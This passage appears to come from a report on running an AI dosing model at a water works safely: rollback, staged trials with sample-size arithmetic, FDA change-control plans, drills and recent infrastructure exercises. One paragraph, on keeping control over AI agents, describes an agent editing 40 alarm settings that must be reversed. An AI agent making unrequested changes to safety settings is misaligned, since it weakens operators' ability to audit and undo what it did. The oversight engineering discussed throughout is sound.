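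Restoring the working file took 182 minutes from the first errors. Finding the cause took 129 of those minutes, and sending out the file took only the last six. Stopping new files first was essential because another bad one could otherwise have replaced the working file within minutes.

The works can return to version 13 without interrupting service because the flow rule controls dosing in the meantime, so a technician can take a week to load and check it. If version 14 were still dosing, the technician would have to do both in the five minutes between doses. Cloudflare's staff, by contrast, had to find the cause while customers' sites were down.

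| What the engineer finds | What to restore |
|---|---|
| The new version learned something wrong, and conditions haven't changed since the old one | The earlier version, as a bundle |
| An instrument or data file is faulty | The instrument or file, with the same model |
| Somebody altered the model file | A clean copy of the same version, once staff have closed the way in |
| The process has changed since the earlier version | No model; keep the flow rule until a suitable version is ready |

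The works has the problems described in the second and fourth rows. Restoring version 13 would solve neither, so the flow rule is safer, even though it is less precise than a suitable model.

### What is still wrong once the software is right

When Knight's orders stopped, it owned about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. Its loss came from these positions, and no software could undo the trades that created them. After the good file was in place, Cloudflare needed more than two and a half hours to restart failed services and absorb returning traffic. A surge of login attempts overloaded its control panel from 14:40 to 15:30.

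At the water works, correcting the dose doesn't fix the underdosed water already in the tank. Once staff have dealt with that water, reopening the outlet creates a problem like Cloudflare's, because the town has been drawing on its reservoirs and an operator may want to refill them quickly. The operator should refill them over several hours at close to normal flow. At twice the usual flow, water would cross the contact tank in 20 minutes instead of 40, so the chlorine would have less time to work and every time limit in the procedure would be wrong.

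Changes made by AI agents also belong on this list. Carlucci and colleagues say that keeping control of a system includes being able to reverse AI-made changes in time, as well as being able to constrain, audit and halt the system. If an agent has edited 40 alarm settings, restoring last month's version of the agent leaves all 40 edits in place. Someone has to find the edits in the log and reverse them one at a time, or restore the settings from a copy made before the agent edited them.

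### Trying a new version before trusting it

If version 14 cannot handle the second source, the works needs a version 15 trained on both sources. The safest way to introduce it is in stages, with the conditions for stopping written down before the trial begins. The stage lengths and conditions here are placeholders, except the 104 days, which come from the calculation below.

| Stage | What version 15 controls | Length | Stop if |
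|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing; it runs on past records | 1 day | Any dose would have left less than 0.5 mg/L |
| Shadow | Nothing; it proposes doses while the flow rule sets them | 104 days | The same, or it misses a dose |
| One unit | One plant, or at a company with a single works, weekday day shifts | 4 weeks | One chlorine reading is below 0.5 mg/L, or the flow rule has to take over twice in a day |
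| Wider use | A few more plants at a time, or all hours | 4 weeks per step | The same, or the drift alarm sounds |

The shadow stage is cheap because nobody drinks water that version 15 has dosed, so it can last much longer than the stages that follow. How long depends on how rare a fault the works wants to catch. If a fault affects a fraction p of doses at random, the chance of seeing it at least once in n doses is

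1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance, n has to be about 3/p. The last column gives the time for a company like K-water that runs the same trial at 43 plants.

| Fault affects | Doses needed | At one works | At 43 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dose in 100 | 299 | 25 hours | 35 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 days | 6 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 104 days | 2.4 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | Almost 3 years | 24 days |

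A one-week trial has only an 18 per cent chance of catching a fault that affects 1 dose in 10,000, even though that fault would produce about ten bad doses a year.

Even 104 days may be too short, because real faults occur under particular conditions rather than at random. Suppose version 15 fails only when heavy rain reaches the second source, which happens about four times a year. The trial would have to run for nine months to have a 95 per cent chance of including one such storm, even though version 15 would propose nearly 79,000 doses in that time. Using 43 plants has the same weakness, because the trial would cover only 2.4 days of weather. Replaying past storms helps, but only those since the works connected the second source. The engineer should therefore list the conditions that version 15 has to encounter during the trial and extend the trial until it has encountered them, a requirement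 that Knight's staged release lacked.

A strict stopping condition will also stop some good versions. If the works rejected version 15 at the first bad dose, it would fail a 104-day trial about a quarter of the time even if it gave only 1 bad dose in 100,000. It makes more sense to pause at the first bad dose and look for the cause, with a written rule that a second one ends the trial.

Cloudflare adopted staged release after its outage. It says that in that incident and another on 5 December 2025, a faulty change reached its whole network in seconds without being tested. According to *Code Orange*, Cloudflare's account of the repairs it completed in 2026, most configuration changes now go out gradually, and software monitors the network's health and reverses changes that cause trouble. For one major service, changes reach non-paying customers first. If the software can't read a new file,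 it keeps using the old one.

A water works can copy most of this, but the last rule needs an exception for measurements. Keeping the last good file is safe for a list of features because the list changes slowly. The underdose happened because the stuck organic matter instrument kept its last good measurement.

Cloudflare also found that its staff needed the company's network to log in to the tools for repairing that network. It has since built backup access to 18 important services. The works should likewise check that its stored bundles aren't on the machine it would have to disconnect, or accessible only through the account it would have to disable.

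### Conditions for returning to service

Suppose the replay shows that the instrument was at fault, not version 14. A technician replaces the instrument, and an engineer adds a check that switches dosing to the flow rule if an input hasn't changed for an hour. Version 14 can then return to service under four conditions.

| Condition | What it means for version 14 |
|---|---|
| Cause found or bounded | With the correct organic matter figure, the replay gives a dose of about 1.6 mg/L instead of 0.9 |
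| Fix tested on the recorded incident | In a replay of that night, the new check hands dosing to the flow rule at 2:40, before the second source opens |
| Limits tightened at first | For four weeks: day shifts only, at least 1.4 mg/L while the second source is open, and a switch to the flow rule after one low reading instead of three |
| A named person signs | The operations manager, who did not make the repair |

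If nobody finds the cause, the works can still bound the risk by showing that no dose the model can request would do harm. The minimum dose of 1.4 mg/L ensures this as long as the mixed water never uses up more than 0.9 mg/L, so the argument depends on that 0.9 figure being right. The tight limit also removes much of the model's advantage over the flow rule, and a company might reasonably decide that the model isn't worth running.

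Testing the fix on the recorded incident is necessary, but a fix can be too specific to one incident. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight repaired that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised the firm for not considering its controls more broadly, and noted that Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. Ten months later, a different fault caused the much larger loss. At the works, the check for unchanged readings should cover the flow meter as well. The check would also miss an instrument that drifts slowly, so the engineer should replay the night with a drifting reading too.

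A signature adds little if the person doesn't know what they are vouching for. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed an annual certificate required by the SEC's rules. The certificate should have stated that the company's controls complied with the rule, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed a supporting report with a similar mistake. All of them believed that Knight was complying. The works' form should put each result next to the signature, such as "replay of 3:00 dose: 1.6 mg/L", so that it is easy to see if a manager has signed without a result.

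### Approving changes in advance

A full review of every update would be slow, and a company might leave a drifting model uncorrected to avoid it. American law addresses this problem for medical devices. A manufacturer normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a significant change to a device. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21, § 360e–4*, which Congress added in 2022, the FDA can instead approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

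The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what such a plan should contain for devices that use AI. The August 2025 edition has the same three parts. The right-hand column sketches a plan for the water works.

| Part | For a medical device | For the dosing model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes | Retrain once a year on new data from the two present sources. A third source or wider dose limits need a full review |
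| Modification protocol | How the company will collect data, retrain, test and update, with pass marks set in advance | Test on records kept out of training; no dose that would leave under 0.5 mg/L; average error at most 0.01 mg/L worse than version 14's; then the staged trial |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together | Effects on the flow rule, the alarms and everything that reads the model's outputs |

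If a new version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer must record the failure and may not release the change. It can test again only if it traces the failure to something outside the plan. The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the original device and the last version, which prevents a slow decline. If the works compared each version only with the one before, and allowed it to be 0.01 mg/L less accurate, accuracy could fall by 0.1 mg/L over ten updates without any of them failing.

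The FDA's examples, which are all hypothetical, show when a manufacturer has to apply again despite having a plan. In one, the plan lets a manufacturer retrain software that warns of instability in intensive-care patients, to reduce false alarms. After retraining, the software can also predict instability before it starts, but the manufacturer has to apply again to advertise this because the plan has no test for predictions. In another, a manufacturer makes a change that is in its plan for ventilator software but has to apply again because it judges the result against a different reference standard. The works could apply the same rule to version 15 if somebody replaced the hand tests with a cheaper kit halfway through the trial.

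The FDA's approach does not fully fit the water works. The FDA reviews a plan before a company may use it and can take legal action if the company departs from it. The water works would need someone else to review its plan and enforce it, perhaps the drinking-water regulator or an engineer from a neighbouring utility. If the works buys its dosing model, the vendor would have to write most of the plan, and the works could make approval of the plan a condition of the contract.

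The law also requires the device to stay safe and effective *without* the planned changes, which is reasonable when its surroundings stay much the same. But version 13 became unsafe without anyone changing it, on the day the works connected a second source. A plan for infrastructure therefore needs an expiry condition. Any change to the process, such as a new source, a new chemical or a replaced instrument, should suspend the plan until someone has reviewed the model again.

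In its recommendations, the FDA mentions rollback only in an appendix, as one of many example questions. It asks whether there will be criteria or a plan for resetting devices to an earlier version, "if applicable", and leaves the manufacturer to work out the answer. For the dosing model, the plan could be a single line that the engineer updates with every release: "If version 15 fails, restore version 14 with bundle 14-C, but only while the works uses its two present sources; otherwise stay on the flow rule."

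## Testing the procedures and judging the proof

The water works now has written procedures for low chlorine, escalation, fallback, quarantine and rollback. An inspector, board member or regulator could read them and check that each has a trigger, a time limit and an end condition. To find out whether the outlet valve closes or whether the duty manager's phone number is right, they would need test results and some idea of how much each kind of test can prove.

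### Five kinds of test

The tests in this table run from the least realistic to the most.

| Test | At the water works | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review | Someone compares the procedures with the plant drawings, the rota and the phone list | Missing steps, wrong names, time limits that don't add up | Whether anyone can do the work in time |
| Table-top exercise | Staff talk through the night the instrument stuck | Disagreement about who decides | How long the work takes |
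| Simulator | An operator uses copies of the control screens, connected to a simulated tank | Decisions under pressure, even in dangerous situations | Faults the simulation leaves out, such as a stiff valve |
| Injected fault on a test system | An engineer freezes an input to a copy of version 14 on spare equipment | Whether the software switches, raises alarms and keeps its log | Whether the real pump and valve respond |
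| Planned operation without the AI | The works runs on the flow rule for three days and doses by hand for one shift | Whether staff can keep the service going | Whether they would notice a fault and switch in time |

Table-top exercises are inexpensive and good at exposing confusion about authority. The SANS Institute reports that delays in both real incidents and table-tops often come from uncertainty over who leads containment or who may isolate a control system. A facilitator at the works could ask the night operator, the duty manager and the process engineer separately who may reopen the outlet. If they give three different answers, the procedure needs revising.

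Table-tops can produce measurements too. Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, analysed 23 teams, most of them students, in five exercises on cyberattacks. Software logged and timestamped every action as teams attempted up to 18 milestones, such as blocking a suspicious internet address. Given one completed milestone and one missed one, a statistical model using the logs and the teams' e-mails could distinguish them about 80 per cent of the time. An instructor could perhaps use such records to spot a team in difficulty. But the researchers predicted success within the exercise, not in a real incident, and the teams acted through simulated tools. Similarly, a works that times its table-top measures how long people take to discuss closing a valve, not how long they take to close it.

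### What is safe to try on a live plant

Few grid operators would allow simulated cyberattacks on their live systems, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Does practice make perfect?* (2024). The US Department of Energy therefore funds Liberty Eclipse, an annual exercise in which a team stages mock attacks on a real power system on an island in New York. The equipment is live but not connected to the main grid.

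In slides for the same talk, Culler (2024) reports that security staff detected hostile activity on the control equipment but did not know what it meant for the power supply or how to warn the people running it. A table-top exercise could easily miss this, because the facilitator normally describes each event in words that everyone understands. In another case, participants knew that the attackers had disabled a device but couldn't work out how. When participants get stuck, Culler advises treating that as a useful result and asking what the company would do next if it happened in a working plant.

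The water works can decide which faults to inject on the live plant by considering how the plant would respond to the false information. A false low chlorine reading makes the plant controller start the flow rule and close the outlet, which harms nobody while the reservoirs are full. A false healthy reading makes the controller do nothing, so any real underdosing during the test could go unnoticed. The works can therefore try the false low reading on the live plant, as long as somebody tests the real water by hand. It should use only the test system for false healthy readings, deliberate underdosing and tampering with version 14.

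Running on the flow rule for three days is fairly safe, but three dry days in June would show little about how well the rule works in heavy rain. Staff who know the date also won't be surprised by the switch.

### A drill that misses its limit

Culler describes three ways to prepare participants. They can know nothing, know what kind of activity to look for, or know exactly what will happen and when. Knowing nothing is the most realistic, but it isn't always fair or safe. The works might tell its operators that a drill will take place in March without saying which night.

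On the chosen night the reservoirs are full, so the outlet can actually close. From 3:05 to 3:20 an engineer feeds the plant controller false readings of 0.1 mg/L, as if version 14 had underdosed since 3:00. An observer with a stopwatch stands by the outlet valve. The real water is fine, so when the operator tests the tank, the observer hands over a card with a low result. The works should explain shortcuts like this beforehand. At Liberty Eclipse, the organisers gave the mock attackers some passwords to save time, and a few participants thought this was cheating.

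The controller starts the flow rule at 3:17 and orders the valve to close at 3:25. The valve sticks partway. The operator, still at the tank, hears the motor straining and starts winding the valve shut by hand at 3:29. This takes 15 minutes, so the outlet closes at 3:44. In a real incident, under-chlorinated water would have been leaving the works for four minutes.

The limits for the switch, the log and the time without AI are placeholders.

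| Measure | How to measure it | Limit | First drill | Repeat, valve motor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | First bad dose to third low reading | 15 minutes | 15 | 15 |
| Time to reach a decision-maker | First call to a manager until one answers | 30 minutes | 19 | 4 |
| Time to contain | First bad dose until the outlet is fully shut | 40 minutes | **44** | 37 |
| Success of the switch | Doses missed during the change to the flow rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
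| Completeness of the log | Correct entries out of those required | 12 of 12 | **11** | 12 |
| Time run without AI | Hours with version 14 off and the chlorine in range | 24 hours | 24 | Not tested |

The incorrect log entry may be the most worrying result. The controller recorded "outlet closed, 3:25" because it logs the command it sends, not the position of the valve. An inspector who judged the drill from the log alone would have passed it.

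The time to reach a decision-maker was within its limit, but the duty manager's number belonged to someone who had left the company, and the deputy answered only after the first 15 minutes had run out. If the deputy had not answered either, the operator would have had to wind a valve and decide whether to warn the town at the same time.

The works frees the valve and fits a sensor that shows its position. From then on, staff close the valve once a month and ring every number on the list. The controller will now raise an alarm if the valve isn't shut two minutes after the order. The alarm isn't enough by itself, because if the motor failed again, it would sound at 3:27 and the operator would finish winding the valve shut at 3:42 at the earliest, still two minutes late.

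A second powered valve would solve this, but it takes months to arrive. Until then, the engineer programs the controller to order the closure at 3:20 instead of 3:25. The alarm for a stuck valve then sounds at 3:22, and an operator who is already at the valve can shut it by 3:37. The earlier order leaves the operator three minutes instead of eight to cancel a needless closure, which is too short for a hand test. The operator also has to stay within eight minutes' walk of the valve all night, since winding it shut has to begin by 3:25.

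Kathy Hsu argues in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) that closing a repair ticket shows only that someone did the work, so teams should repeat the test that exposed the weakness. At the works, repeating the test with the repaired valve would check the repair but not the new timing, so the engineer repeats it with the valve motor switched off.

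The last measure, time run without AI, can be high without indicating a failure. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI is reshaping enterprise resiliency* recommends setting separate targets for restoring a service and for restoring trust in the AI behind it. After a fault, the works may restore safe dosing within minutes but wait a week for a manager to approve version 14's return. If the water stays good, that week without the model is better evidence of readiness than a quick restart.

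### How much a clean record proves

Say the works then runs ten drills and meets every limit in all of them. A board member might conclude that the procedure is reliable. As in version 15's trial, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the chance that a drill fails. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large

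If a procedure passes all ten drills, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 26 per cent. A procedure that fails one time in four would still pass all ten more than 5 per cent of the time, so ten clean drills don't rule out a failure rate that high.

| Drills | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 10 | 26 per cent | 39 per cent |
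| 20 | 14 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 30 | 10 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 100 | 3 per cent | 5 per cent |

The right-hand column matters because companies will be tempted to leave a failure out once they have repaired its cause. That can be reasonable, since the repaired plant differs from the one that failed, but a company that restarts its count after every failure will always have a clean record. An inspector should ask for the complete list of drills, including abandoned ones, and for the repeat test that justified each restart.

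The formula also assumes independent drills. If six operators do five drills each, the works has 30 results, but an operator who always samples from the wrong tap will fail in the same way every time. A common correction divides the number of drills by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of drills per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Borchers and colleagues estimated a figure of 0.20 for results within the same team. If the operators were similar, 30 drills would count as about 17, and the upper bound would rise from 10 to 16 per cent. This is only a rough guide, since operators at a water works may differ from one another much more or much less than those teams did.

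Recording the response time in each drill gives more information than recording only whether it passed. If the duty manager answers after 7 minutes on average in ten drills, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the 15-minute limit is 2.7 standard deviations above that average. If response times follow a bell curve, the upper bound on the chance of missing the limit is about 7 per cent, compared with 26 per cent from counting passes. But a bell curve leaves out the worst delays, such as those caused by a phone left in a car, so it would be unwise to rely on the lower figure without a deputy on the list.

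None of these bounds covers faults that the works hasn't drilled. Thapa and colleagues want evidence that a system stays safe when attacks and operating stresses combine, not just when each occurs alone. A works with 12 scenarios would have 66 pairs, too many to drill. It could start with pairs that share a cause, such as a power dip that stops both the analyser and the telephones.

Testing incident response plans only as often as the rules require can't establish a low failure rate either, though it may keep people familiar with the plans. Graham explains in *GridEx VIII* that one North American grid standard requires companies to test their plans at least every 15 months, and another requires it at least every 36 months. At the minimum rate, a company would need more than a decade to collect ten tests under the shorter interval and nearly three decades under the longer one.

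### Published exercises in 2025 and 2026

The large exercises of the past two years tested conditions closer to prolonged manual operation than to AI failure. MITRE's *5 Steps to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for a Cyber War* (2025) describes a classified table-top exercise in December 2024, in which more than 200 participants from 70 organisations worked through a cyber conflict lasting weeks to months. It reports that organisations often overestimate their backup communications and that many contingency plans cover only isolated events. Mutual-aid agreements between neighbours may fail when everyone needs help at once, so a works that plans to borrow water may not be able to.

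MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, also recommends training staff to operate manually. The recommendation came from a table-top discussion in which nobody had to run a plant by hand, so the exercise couldn't show how long staff could keep one running that way.

GridEx VIII, the North American electricity industry's exercise of November 2025, drew more than 370 organisations, up from about 250 two years earlier. SecurityWeek's *Over 370 Organizations Take Part in GridEx VIII Grid Security Exercise* (2025) reports that water and telecommunications companies also took part. The scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). The publicised elements did not include a failing AI system. NERC released its lessons-learned report on 2 March. According to the American Public Power Association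 (2026), it contains recommendations, observations, participation figures and improvements for the next exercise in 2027.

AI featured in Cyber Shield 2026, a National Guard exercise that covered the control systems of power and water plants. But the New Hampshire National Guard describes AI as an emerging technology that shapes intelligence collection and network defence, not as a controller that goes wrong. The exercise is more useful as a model of assessment than as a test of AI failures. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that its assessors spend the first week in training, and that each team gets a report on its strengths and deficiencies within 30 days. An organiser added that operational technology is still new to many participants.

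An earlier CISA table-top exercise did cover incidents in AI-enabled systems. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* tells water companies that the exercise aimed, among other things, to assess how well agencies, companies and foreign partners share information. That would help the works warn its neighbours about a bad update, but it wouldn't help the night operator switch to the flow rule.

AI companies have also been rehearsing. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) cites a report by the news site Axios that they are preparing for "the day after" a catastrophe that might shut off power or water. Lawson objects that the press treats the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. The objection seems fair, because an exercise can show how people respond to an event but not how likely the event is.

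The rest of the recent material is advice. On 5 May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative on isolating and recovering plants. WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026) passed the news on to the water sector. According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, operators should plan to run safely while cut off for weeks to months, and assume that the internet, telecommunications and vendors may be unreliable. Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* adds that CISA wants operators to practise switching to manual operation in tabletop exercises and drills, and to look for recovery steps that depend on a licensing server.

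The works can easily test that last point by restarting version 14 on a spare machine with no outside connection. If the software needs to check its licence online, the model could become unavailable just when the works is isolated. The drafting assistant would be unavailable in any case.

Industry groups give similar advice. The OT Cyber Coalition based its 18 recommendations on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, and a trade group for infrastructure operators urged chief executives in November to test response and recovery (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*). But the public accounts of these exercises give no measured time for a plant that lost an AI controller, or for one that staff ran by hand for days, so regulators have no benchmark for a good result.

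Results would be hard to compare even if companies published them. Hsu points out that one team may count an alert as a success while another requires containment. The drill at the water works succeeded at 3:15 if an alert is enough, but it failed at 3:40 by the works' own limit.

Hsu therefore proposes that agencies and operators agree on what counts as success before a joint exercise. They would record how long decisions took, whether containment worked, how containment affected the service, and whether partners received evidence they could use. Their reports would state which systems they tested, when, and what they left out. The proposal comes from a commentary and has not been trialled, but it would take little effort to adopt, and an inspector could already ask for most of it.

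### What small utilities can afford

A utility with three operators may reasonably say that it can't do all this. Suppose a table-top exercise takes 18 hours of staff time (five people for two hours each, plus a day of preparation) and a night drill takes 40 (six people for four hours each, plus two days of preparation). Four drills a year would take 160 hours, or a month of one person's working time, and after two and a half years without a failure the upper bound on the failure rate would still be 26 per cent.

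Ready-made exercises save much of the preparation. Graham describes GridEx-in-a-Box, a reduced version of the grid exercise with two short scenarios and a slide deck with notes for the facilitator. The industrial control systems package from CISA (2024) is a manual that a company completes with its own name, date and details. However, these exercises fit a particular site less closely. GridEx-in-a-Box covers physical and cyber attacks, so somebody at the works would still have to write the part of the scenario in which version 14 drifts.

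Small utilities can also pool their results. If ten works with the same procedure each ran three drills without a failure, the 30 drills together would bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 10 per cent. But that bound applies only to the average across the group, so each works would still have to test its own equipment, including whether its valve closes.

Utilities can also get outside help with exercises. CISA plans and runs exercises that range from two-hour seminars to large international operations, and Liberty Eclipse is open to small utilities and cooperatives. Taxpayers bear much of the cost, but the utility still has to release staff who may be the only ones able to run the plant. A cheaper option is to swap observers with a neighbouring plant for one night a year, though the observers would need some training and may be too polite to report a failure.

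A small utility could also decide not to use AI for control. The joint guidance on AI in OT asks companies to consider whether AI is appropriate for a given task, as the law firm Pillsbury points out, and to keep up their manual skills if they do use it. CyberScoop gives the example of a generative model that misreads odd sensor data at a water plant and whose recommendation changes the chemical dose. That example concerns language models, and the case against a narrow dosing model is weaker. At a works with one steady source, the flow rule may be nearly as good as version 14, so the works would lose little by giving up the model. Where the water changes quickly, the works would have to add more chemical to stay safe, or pay someone to watch the water and adjust the dose.

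Giving up the model would also save less testing than it seems. The works could drop most of the monitoring and the drills for quarantine and rollback, but it would still need the night drill. Version 14 didn't cause the stuck valve, the wrong phone number or the false log entry, and all three could occur at a works that had never used AI. A utility that can't manage even one night drill a year probably shouldn't let a model set the dose.
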